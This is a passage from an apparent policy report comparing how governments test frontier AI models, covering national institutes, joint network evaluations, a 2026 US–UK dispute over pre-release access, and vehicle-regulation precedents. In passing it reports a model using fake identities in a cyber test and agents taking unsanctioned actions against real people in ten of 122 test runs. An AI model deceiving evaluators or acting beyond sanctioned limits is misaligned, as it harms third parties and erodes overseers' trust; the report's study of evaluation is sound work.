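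That decision gives the Australian institute a clear purpose. If regulators for medicines, consumer goods and privacy are to handle AI under laws written before it existed, somebody has to tell them what the new systems can do and where the old laws fall short. An adviser can do this without early access to every model, but it needs enough skill to read foreign test results critically. Having an institute also lets both countries join the Network as contributors.

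With about A$7.5 million a year, Australia's institute could employ perhaps 25 specialists if each cost A$300,000 including overheads. That would be enough people to repeat a few important tests and question the tests others run, but the institute could run the most thorough tests for biological weapons risks only occasionally.

### New Zealand relies on the laws it has

In mid-2024 New Zealand's cabinet chose a "light-touch" approach to AI and rejected a separate AI law, and the national AI strategy of July 2025 did not provide for a testing institute. Ministers argued that existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already apply to AI. They were more worried that New Zealand businesses were slow to use AI and that uncertainty about new rules would hold them back further. The strategy also states that the country should focus on adopting AI instead of developing its own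 foundation models.

The argument for relying on existing law is strongest for ordinary products. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers, the consumer-protection authority can act without knowing anything about the model's internals. Existing law helps less with dangers that appear before anyone has suffered a loss. If a new model could break into a power company's network, New Zealand officials would not find out through privacy or consumer law. They would have to learn it from the developer or from another government's tests.

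## What explains the differences between countries?

Britain employs more than a hundred technical experts to test AI models, while New Zealand has no public body that does so. The usual argument for public testing is that the harm could be severe, some of the necessary knowledge is secret, and a developer's claims are expensive to check. This argument doesn't explain the difference, because it rests on features of the technology that are the same in both countries, where people use much the same models.

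Some variation makes sense because, in Stein and colleagues' procedure, a government also considers who has the staff, skill and access to run a test, and a small state may have none of these. But by that reasoning the United States should do the most public testing, since it has the money, the experts and most of the leading developers, yet its civilian testing body's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

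| Jurisdiction | Main public body | Money | Staff | Can it demand a frontier model? | Who does most of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute, in the prime minister's office | $80 million a year | Over 100 technical experts | No | Developers and the institute |
| United States | Centre in the standards agency NIST | $10 million a year | About a dozen in 2024 | No | Developers; the centre and the NSA by agreement |
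| European Union | AI Office, in the Commission | €9 million in outside contracts | 36 in the evaluation unit | Yes | Developers and outsiders they engage |
| France | INESIA, a network of four public bodies | Unknown | Unknown | No | Developers; the four bodies |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency (planned) | Unknown | Unknown | No | Developers; the EU's AI Office if needed |
| China | Internet regulator (CAC) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for public services | Developers, then officials |
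| Japan | Institute in an IT agency | Unknown | About 23 | No | Companies, using the institute's guides |
| South Korea | Institute in a state laboratory | $7–14 million a year | At least 30 | No | Developers; the institute tests some models |
| Singapore | Institute at a university | $8 million a year | Unknown | No | Developers; private firms test applications |
| India | Hub under the IT ministry | $2 million to start | Unknown | No | Developers; universities build tools |
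| Canada | Institute in the innovation ministry | $7 million a year | Unknown | No | Developers; the institute funds research |
| Australia | Institute in the industry department | $5 million a year | Unknown | No | Developers; the institute tests some systems |
| New Zealand | None | None | None | No | Developers and foreign governments |

The amounts are rough and not fully comparable. The American figure leaves out whatever the NSA spends, and the European one covers only outside help. Britain's is the most secure. DSIT, the department that housed the institute until July 2026, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30.

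### Where the developers are

A government with AI developers at home has more reason to understand their models and can more easily reach the people who build them. South Korea fits this explanation, since its companies build large models and its institute helped evaluate one from Kakao. So does New Zealand, which has decided to adopt foreign models instead of developing its own.

Britain fits this pattern less well. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company, and the British institute is best known for testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

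Having domestic AI developers can also make a government less eager to test models. In 2023, France and Germany proposed that developers of large models regulate themselves. Each had a young company building such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and may have wanted to protect it. Because the presence of domestic developers could explain either more testing or less, this explanation is hard to refute.

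Where developers are based explains which governments have power over them. The American government took two Anthropic models off the market by sending a letter, which no British minister could have done, however good the institute's tests were.

### Habits of product regulation

The EU fits this explanation. It regulates AI products much as it regulates lifts and medical devices, so its member states already had relevant agencies and terminology.

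The United States doesn't fit, because it regulates some products strictly and others loosely. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that by early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The FDA examines the evidence before a device is sold and can recall it afterwards. An American company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that analyses X-rays, but no federal statute requires anyone to examine a frontier model.

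American manufacturers certify their own cars, while European ones need an authority's approval. But the American road-safety agency also crash-tests cars and publishes the results, as ABC News points out. A president could cite those tests as a precedent for state testing of AI, or the manufacturers' certificates as a precedent for self-policing.

Established regulatory habits seem to matter most when AI is part of a product that an agency already regulates. For AI in medical devices, the FDA could use its existing powers. No agency was responsible for general-purpose models, so each government had to decide afresh whether to evaluate them itself.

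### Security, consumers or industry

A government's description of the problem is a better guide to what it tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's description of its job, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security and to compare American systems with those of adversaries, but does not list biased or misleading answers to ordinary customers.

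The centre's work follows these priorities. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in the summer of 2026. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre was silent about its findings, but this evidently wasn't true for every Chinese model.

Japan and Singapore treat AI largely as a matter of industrial policy, and their public bodies help companies test their own products. Canada's institute belongs to a national strategy for "commercialisation, standards and research", according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a 2024 comparison of four institutes. The EU's rules for hiring tools and credit scoring resemble consumer protection.

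France is harder to explain because security concerns led Britain to hire a hundred specialists but led France only to coordinate four existing bodies.

An institute's official name can also mislead. Araujo and colleagues record that by May 2024 the British institute was testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and whether they had dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. It kept the name AI Safety Institute for another nine months.

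Sometimes a government probably chooses the agency before deciding what to test, as China did with its internet regulator. If a health ministry had taken charge of chatbots instead, the test questions might have been about medicine.

### Money and scientists

Some countries do little testing because they lack money. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes one institute for all of Africa, which makes sense where few countries could afford their own. The institute would build on Kenya's involvement in the international network of institutes. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region, and work with universities and local regulators.

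Wealth doesn't explain the differences among rich countries. Singapore and Britain spend a little over a dollar per inhabitant a year on their AI institutes, Canada and Australia spend less than 20 cents, and the United States spends about three cents on its centre. Germany has the money and the engineers for a national team to test frontier models, but has chosen not to set one up.

Qiao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on income in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the November 2026 study that assessed 24 countries. They asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used public documents to answer them. The questions belong to 22 indicators, which form six dimensions:

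- laws, regulators and other institutions
- safety research and testing
- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks
- detecting risks and responding when something goes wrong
- accountability for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- international cooperation, training and public participation

The researchers grade each country on every indicator, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. The grade depends on which conditions the country meets, not on how many. For safety research, an S requires a national research body or programme, dedicated funding, an official method for assessing risk, and a national report published since 2024. A country gets a C if its own researchers have only published papers or joined international work. An S or an A counts as a "relatively stable" arrangement. The researchers don't add up the grades or rank the countries.

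The 13 high-income countries did best overall, with stronger institutions, safety research and evaluation. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were well below them and roughly level with each other. The three poorer countries were weakest in technical evaluation and accountability. The upper-middle-income countries most needed to improve accountability and international cooperation.

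About two-thirds of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards. Nearly half had them for safety research, fewer than 40% for red teaming and similar tests, and about a fifth for controlling how AI is deployed. This pattern would make sense if money and staff were the constraint, because a country can adopt an international standard cheaply, while red teaming requires specialists, tools and steady funding.

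These grades are less informative about state testing, however, because Qiao and colleagues also count the work of companies and universities. A country can earn credit when its developers publish their own red-team results. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so Germany gets credit for powers that the Commission holds. On the indicator for regulators, a country with only a safety institute gets a C, while a country without one can get an A if it has a coordinating body, a regulator with legal powers, and recent guidance or enforcement.

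The findings by income are also based on few countries, especially in the poorest group, where one country makes up a third of the result. Qiao and colleagues conclude that income does not fully explain the differences.

### The party in power

The American centre looks like strong evidence that the party in power matters. A Democratic administration founded it to work on safety, and a Republican one turned it towards security and competition with China. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) left open whether the centre would survive.

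The Center for AI Standards and Innovation survived on the same $10 million a year. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who attributed its survival to support from both parties, industry and the public. Carson's group favours such a body, so it had an interest in describing the support as broad.

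Events in June 2026 gave this view some support. On 9 June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Budd, cites that report and points to the centre's research on security vulnerabilities in a Chinese model.

On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). Some Republican legislators were trying to make the centre permanent while a Republican White House was restricting it.

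Britain is a clear exception to the party explanation. A Conservative prime minister founded its institute, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. In both countries, a change of government affected the institute's name and emphasis more than the decision to have one.

### Imitation after summits

Governments may also set up testing bodies because other governments have them. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar by October 2024, and called this perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments had adopted in similar form. They found that British preparations for the Bletchley summit had heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes. All three countries' institutes took on the same main functions of research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the centre of each.

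Japan fits this explanation best. It opened its institute three months after the Bletchley summit, but said the institute would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' evaluations. At the time of the study, other countries had adopted the name and structure of an institute, but only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

India imitated other countries' institutes but changed the model. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, saw India's consultations about an institute as a sign that the model was spreading beyond rich countries. Araujo and colleagues expected a second wave of institutes to promote innovation and the benefits of AI alongside safety, and noted that Indian discussions centred on health, education and agriculture. India's institute did differ from Britain's, with its projects spread among universities and firms.

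The EU and China had begun their own approaches before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The EU had been designing its AI law since 2021, and China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023. Germany signed the Seoul statement on building a network of institutes but did not create a British-style institute.

Araujo and colleagues chose not to examine why the institutes emerged, so they document the resemblance but don't establish its cause. Even the order of events depends on what counts as a founding. They date the British and American institutes to November 2023, which makes it possible that the two governments developed the idea together. OMFIF dates the British institute to April 2023, when the taskforce began, and the American one to February 2024. That ten-month gap makes the Americans look more like imitators.

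### What thirteen cases can show

Each of the six explanations can be true or false of a country, which allows 64 combinations, but the table has only 13 jurisdictions. Several explanations also tend to be true of the same countries. Britain is rich, treats frontier AI as a security problem and hosted the first summit, so its large institute supports all three explanations equally.

Rost had the same difficulty when comparing six ways of overseeing AI, including the British institute and the EU's AI Act. Oversight seemed to work less well where the AI was more capable, but the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, and Rost could not separate the two possible causes with only six cases. Rost therefore offers the patterns as hypotheses. One person also made all the ratings, and left out China because assessing it fairly would have required reading its rules in Chinese.

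Reliance on English-language sources is a wider problem. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review that compares the United States, China and France, uses mostly such sources. It warns that missing evidence does not prove that a country lacks capacity. The same caution applies to every "unknown" in the table and to any secret testing by intelligence agencies.

The selection of countries also limits what the table can explain. Twelve of the 13 jurisdictions have or plan a public body with some role in evaluating AI, while most of the world's countries have none. The table can suggest why the countries that acted did so in different ways, but not why most countries haven't acted.

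Changes within one country are somewhat better evidence, because geography and legal traditions stay the same. Britain's government moved to the left in July 2024 and the United States' moved to the right in January 2025, yet both removed "safety" from their institute's name within four months of each other. This counts against party as the main cause of the new names, although the two decisions were not quite independent, since British ministers reportedly wanted to stay close to the new American administration.

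The cases suggest that different explanations apply to different parts of the decision. Imitation helps explain why so many governments set up an institute within two years, and how each government saw the problem helps explain what it tests. Lack of money limits how much poorer countries can do. None of the six explanations accounts well for the size of the British effort. Rishi Sunak's personal interest may have mattered more than any of them, though a single case cannot establish that.

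### Three reasons a state may not test

Governments that do little testing may have very different reasons. Some think testing isn't the state's job. Germany, France and Italy took this view of foundation models in 2023, and New Zealand's ministers still do. More money probably wouldn't lead such a government to hire testers, though a serious accident might.

Other governments lack the means to build this capacity. Supporters of an African institute want local testing but cannot yet pay for it, and India's institute began with about $2 million. Funding, training and free software such as Britain's Inspect could change what these countries do.

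A third group of countries, including Japan, Canada and Australia, could afford larger institutes but have chosen to rely on allies. Their choice is sensible as long as the ally has access to the models, tests for the dangers these countries care about and passes on what it finds.

In practice, governments often have a mix of these reasons, and official statements don't always separate them. A minister who cannot afford a testing body has an incentive to say that the country doesn't need one. A government's response to changed circumstances is more informative. Japan's national plan of December 2025 called for a stronger institute, which suggests that the country's early reliance on others was partly due to limited capacity. Germany has limited itself to supervising products, even as the EU's AI Act gave the Commission power to test models, so a German government that now wanted frontier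 models tested could ask the Commission to do it.

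## What happens when states test together or depend on each other for access?

A country that relies on an ally's tests needs the ally to share its findings, and needs to know whether its own testers would have reached the same result. Governments work on both problems through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the Network and does more published testing than most members, but in autumn 2026 it lost some of its access because of a request from another member, the United States.

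### Ten members with different powers

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement six months earlier but did not join in their own right, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

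Governments could join the Network without a testing body, and Australia did so a year before it announced one. Members' testing bodies also differ widely in their powers. The EU's AI Office can now order a developer to hand over a model, whereas the British and American bodies have to ask. Singapore's institute is part of a university. The Network cannot give a member powers it lacks at home, so each member can contribute only what its own government and the developers allow.

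At the first meeting, the members chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and helping countries with less expertise to take part. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as Britain and the United States had done with their institutes earlier that year, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name describes work that governments can share even if they disagree about regulation. The role gives Britain a say in what members test together but no authority over them.

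### Britain and the United States test together in 2024

The Network's two best-equipped members, the British and American institutes, had already worked together. In April 2024 they signed an agreement to cooperate on testing. That June the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the American one. They then jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1, both before release. Each institute ran its own tests and compared findings with the other, and they published their reports in November and December.

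The joint testing depended on the developers granting access and both governments wanting to cooperate. No treaty or statute required them to do so.

### Do two teams get the same result?

Britain, Singapore and the United States led the Network's first joint exercise, which the members presented in San Francisco. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, on three things:

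- general academic knowledge
- "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model adds claims that are not in the text it was given
- performance in several languages

The exercise was a pilot for later ones. Its main lesson was that small differences in how teams ran a test could change the result, as could techniques for making a model run more efficiently. For example, a hosting company may store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Two teams can then report scores for "Llama 3.1 405B" after testing slightly different versions of it.

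Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The participants tested two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

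How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so a government that relied on it alone could mistake a grading error for a weakness in the model. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human graders, and more testing of the instructions for AI graders.

The samples were large enough to reveal big gaps between languages but not small ones. If the participants spread 6,000 prompts evenly, each category in each language had about 120. If a model answers 90% of those acceptably, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a model that scores 90% in French and 87% in Telugu may be equally safe in both. Differences between human graders can also distort the comparison. If the Kenyan graders are stricter than the French ones, a model that is equally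 safe in both languages will look less safe in Kiswahili.

In July 2025, the same nine members took part in the third exercise, which covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants ran tasks from public benchmarks on both downloadable models and models that only their developers host. They cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores.

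Testers can disagree about agents in more ways than they can about chatbots. For example, they might allow different numbers of attempts. In the British institute's tests in April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in three of ten tries. If 30% was its true success rate, a team that allowed one try would most likely report a failure, while a team that allowed ten would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one success, and both reports would be accurate. Teams might also set different limits on computing time, which could change the results because Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the British limit.

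Testers also find it harder to tell whether an agent is safe or merely incompetent. An agent that never leaks a customer's data may be protecting it, or may have failed to open the file containing it. To find out, testers have to read the record of what the agent did, so they need someone who can do this in every language the test covers.

A government that receives an ally's finding therefore needs to know the exact version of the model, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the grading method. Without these details, it cannot tell whether a different result at home comes from a change in the model or in the test. The exercises identified many reasons for disagreement, but a minister deciding whether to trust a foreign test would also want to know how large the disagreements usually are.

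The first two exercises used downloadable models, which the teams could test without asking a developer. That was sensible for comparing methods, but it gave the Network little practice in sharing unreleased models, which is much more sensitive. The United States, where most of the developers with such models are based, is also not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

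### What the members agreed on

In November 2024 the members agreed that AI risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive and reproducible and should involve many interested parties, and that assessors should repeat them as systems change. In January 2026, under the new name, they published fuller papers on the second and third exercises, including lessons on translation, grading and testing agents.

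These agreements concern good practice, and none sets a level of risk at which a government should act. Members that want to regulate AI would probably disagree with those that don't about what that level should be. The founding members also promised to share research, tools and the results of domestic evaluations, but only "as appropriate", which each government can interpret for itself.

### Which findings to share

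Lara Thurnherr, who also led the study of who should develop evaluations, tries to make "as appropriate" more precise in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). She assumes that the British and American bodies know more than other members because they have the best access to developers, and argues that sharing some of this knowledge is in their own interest. Sharing can help governments agree on standards, so that companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the most lenient country. It can also build trust and let other institutes do useful research instead of repeating what Britain has done.

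There are two main risks. Companies may stop cooperating if an institute passes on their secrets, and a leak may help a rival state or a criminal. Her framework turns these risks into two questions about any piece of information that seems worth sharing:

1. Could it include a company's proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

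If the answer to both is no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, it withholds it from the Network for now but may still share it with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

| Default | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software such as Inspect; definitions of an AI incident |
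| Decide case by case | Early research; forecasts of capabilities and risks; detailed test methods; results of tests, once the model is public |
| Withhold from the Network | Results of pre-release tests before the model is public; access to unreleased models; companies' reports of cyberattacks on them; model weights and other trade secrets |

Detailed test methods show why the middle group is difficult. The members have committed to reproducible assessments, so other institutes need these methods to repeat a British test. But someone who wants to use a model's most dangerous abilities could draw them out with the same methods. Thurnherr suggests that more specific categories would settle many of the unclear cases. An institute might share a cyber test with everyone and keep the equivalent test for biological weapons to itself.

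She also warns that too much sharing could be harmful. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same danger, and a strategy is harder to correct once several governments have copied it.

The proposal is least helpful before a model's release, when members would most want to know what a test found. Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model can break into poorly defended networks. Japan and Canada would want to warn their hospitals and power companies before the release, but by default the institute would tell them nothing until afterwards. Thurnherr has good reasons for this, since a leak could anger the developer or guide an attacker. A short warning without the method or the full results might avoid most of that harm. She suggests something similar for cyber incidents, where institutes could share less detailed reports.

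She expected the framework to need frequent revision, partly because the British and American bodies might lose their information advantage. In the framework, both are insiders deciding what to tell everyone else, but in September 2026 the White House treated Britain as an outsider.

### The White House asks developers to wait

Britain had already had a warning in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models and White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

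On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release but similar American organisations did, which raised fears of a "protectionist" trend.

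The private evaluator METR was one American organisation with early access. It had ten business days with the model and concentrated on whether the model could do AI research (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, and added a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's work was an outside check, but it did not replace British tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

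Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out the British institute. Its announcement said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) pointed out that the institute had earlier caught Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test, but Anthropic did not connect the two events. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

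Other developers were still cooperating. Jones reports that in the same week the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of cyber capability.

On 22 September Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Donald Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to the models released on 22 September.

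According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told *Politico* that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. Another reason, the official said, was that the developers were American, and the administration had followed the same policy with each new frontier model.

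A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic, which appeared to have complied, declined to comment to *Politico*, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed course. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had lobbied privately and that the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

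Nobody publicly explained the reversal. Reuters saw a softer American stance on international safety work, and noted that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. Lobbying may have caused the reversal, or the American agencies may have finished testing the September models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the reversal became public.

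### How good were the reasons?

The security argument has some force. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and officials would want to repair those flaws before more people could use the model. Some of the British institute's tests also carry risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July with internet access and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The White House is not known to have mentioned this incident, but it would have been a better argument than the companies' nationality.

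But the argument supports delaying access for foreign customers more than for a small team of government testers, who work under agreements with the developer and report flaws to it. It is also a poor match for the events of September, because Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were already on sale two days before the request became public. By then, both the British testers and attackers could use them as ordinary customers.

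It is also doubtful that this had been American policy for "every new frontier model", because the British institute had early access to the first Mythos in April and tested Astra in the week of its release. American agencies may have finished with both models first. If so, the policy had until then been compatible with British testing, and the change in September was in how long Britain had to wait.

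A delay in access can have the same effect as a refusal. Outside evaluators often get a few days with a model before release. If American agencies use those days, British evaluators can't test the model until after launch, even though nobody has formally denied them access.

The request was not a legal order, so a developer could have ignored it, but doing so might have been risky. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic already needed the administration's approval for their lists of early partners, although the White House called participation voluntary. A company that needs officials' permission to serve its most important customers is unlikely to defy them over a British test.

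### What a state without developers can lose

Britain has experts to test AI models but no control over the companies that make them. *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had allowed Britain to resume testing developers' models, including even those of Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

The most immediate loss is time. When tests happen before release, a developer can fix a fault before anyone exploits it, and Britain's cyber-defence agency can warn hospitals and power companies. Tests after release can still be accurate, but they leave less time to act on the results.

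The British testers also lost access to the most informative version of the model. They could use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block many of the requests needed to test for dangerous abilities. A government preparing for stolen or less guarded models needs to know what those models can do without such safeguards.

Short gaps in access do little lasting damage to the institute's expertise. At the rate the institute reported in May, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 20% in 40 days. If the gap had lasted a year, the institute would have been designing tests for models it had never examined closely.

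If the American government delays British testing, it also delays Japan and any other country that waits for British results. These countries could turn to the American centre, but it has stopped publishing reports on most models.

Dependence may also make a government more cautious. Burnham wants common international safety standards, while Trump prefers American companies to police themselves, and Butcher expected the two governments to clash. There is no public evidence that the White House used access to influence British policy. But ministers now know that the White House can interrupt the institute's work without a new law or a formal reason, and they may consider this before they criticise American policy or fine an American company.

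### What it can offer in return

Britain's best argument for access is that its tests help those who grant it. Its institute is far better funded than the American centre, and developers have used its findings to fix models before launch. The National Security Agency can do its own cyber testing, but the American government has few civilian scientists to test for other dangers, so American officials who delay the British institute's access give up free help with testing.

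Foreign buyers may also trust a British evaluation of an American model more than one from the US Commerce Department, because Britain has less to gain from the sale. This matters most to developers that want foreign customers, but that trust depends on the institute also publishing unwelcome findings. If Britain softened its reports to keep its access, buyers would have less reason to trust them.

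Smaller states can offer knowledge that a developer lacks. Singapore and Kenya contributed to tests in Malay and Kiswahili, and it would be expensive for a developer to find people who can write and grade such tests in every language its customers speak. This gives developers only a weak reason to cooperate, because few would hold back a release over a poor result in a language with little commercial importance.

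Members need no permission to test downloadable models, improve methods, or examine commercial models after their release. The best downloadable models trail closed ones by only a few months in cyber skills, so a state cut off completely would still learn roughly what the leading models could do half a year earlier.

None of this obliges the United States to keep access open. Britain regained access within weeks, but apparently through a minister's persuasion, and a less influential country might not be able to do the same. The new arrangement is also no firmer than the one that failed, since neither government has published terms setting out how long an American review may take or what Britain may do if the review is late.

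## How could one international regime fit states that evaluate differently?

An arrangement more durable than Britain's informal access to American models would have to include governments that disagree about who should test AI. International regimes for cars, chemicals, computer security and aviation already accommodate disagreements of this kind. Their members kept their own national systems and agreed to trust only specific things, such as a technical rule, a laboratory's data, a certificate or another government's oversight.

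### From 200 evaluations to 20

Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year and sell them all in ten jurisdictions. If every jurisdiction evaluates every model, the total is 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 evaluations a year. Under full mutual recognition, each jurisdiction accepts another's evaluation as its own, so each model needs only one evaluation and the total falls to 20.

Stein and colleagues put the staffing for one in-depth test at 10 to 100 people for a month. At that rate, 200 evaluations would need roughly 170 to 1,700 people working full-time for a year, while 20 would need 17 to 170. Britain's institute alone has over a hundred technical experts, so a group of countries could probably manage 20.

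Twenty evaluations may be too few, because one team can miss something. If each team overlooked a dangerous ability 30% of the time, independently of the others, two teams would both overlook it 9% of the time. Evaluating every model twice would take 40 evaluations, a fifth of the work of testing everywhere. Real teams often use the same methods and software, so they are more likely to miss the same things, and the second evaluation would help less than this.

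### Two agreements on cars

Countries check new cars in two main ways. Under type approval, an authority must approve a design before the maker can sell the car. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the car meets the rules, and the state checks afterwards. Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level* links this split to the existence of two UN agreements on vehicle rules, from 1958 and 1998.

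The 1958 agreement includes mutual recognition. UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), a guide from the UN commission that services both agreements, explains that each member chooses which technical regulations to apply. A member must accept approvals from any other member that applies the same regulation. If Japan and Germany both apply the regulation on headlamps, a Japanese approval is valid in Germany. A member can refuse approvals from an authority that lacks the technical competence to grant them, and can stop applying a regulation with a year's notice.

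Under the 1998 agreement, members write technical regulations together but do not have to accept one another's approvals. A single vote against a regulation blocks it. Members that vote for a regulation must start their national procedure for adopting it, but they can still decide not to adopt it. Members can also keep stricter rules, and a regulation can include easier requirements for developing countries.

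The United States helped lead the negotiations for the 1998 agreement and was the first to sign it. When UNECE published its guide, the United States, China, Canada and India belonged only to this agreement, while the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea belonged to both. The 1958 agreement had 56 members and 149 regulations, compared with 38 members and 20 regulations for the 1998 one.

The 1958 agreement formally admits self-certifying countries, so self-certification alone did not keep the United States out. South Korea, which self-certifies, is a member. Australia is also a member, although it issues no type approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of UN meetings. The larger obstacle seems to be that members must accept other countries' decisions. That may also be the larger obstacle for AI, where governments that disagree about who should test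 could still agree on how to run a test.

An AI version of the 1998 agreement might set the number of attempts and the computing budget for a test of hacking skill. Members would have to trust only the method, not one another's results. Each government could keep its results secret, but it would still have to run its own tests, so the ten jurisdictions might run up to 200 evaluations a year. Developers would save some effort because they could prepare for one kind of test instead of ten.

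If all ten recognised one another's approvals, as under the 1958 agreement, the total would fall to 20. If only six jurisdictions joined, the total would fall to 100, with 20 evaluations shared among the six and 80 needed by the other four.

### Driverless cars join the two agreements

In June 2026, governments adopted matching rules for driverless cars under both agreements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States supported them. Manufacturers must show that a system drives at least as well as a competent human, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They also need an audited system for managing safety and must monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale.

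The negotiators relied more on these duties, and on a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, than on fixed tests with pass marks. This makes the rules a better model for AI than a crash test, because nobody can test a driverless car or an AI model in every situation it might face. GlobalAutoRegs records a car industry representative's view that the result bridges the two agreements and their different ways of certifying cars.

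Even so, the rules will not be identical everywhere. China's representative said its national regulation would include additional, more detailed provisions. The version under the 1958 agreement is also not yet in force. Members have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). Canada's representative recalled that the work had begun a decade earlier. If an AI regime took that long to write its rules, the models they were written for would no longer be in use.

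### Chemical data travel, decisions stay at home

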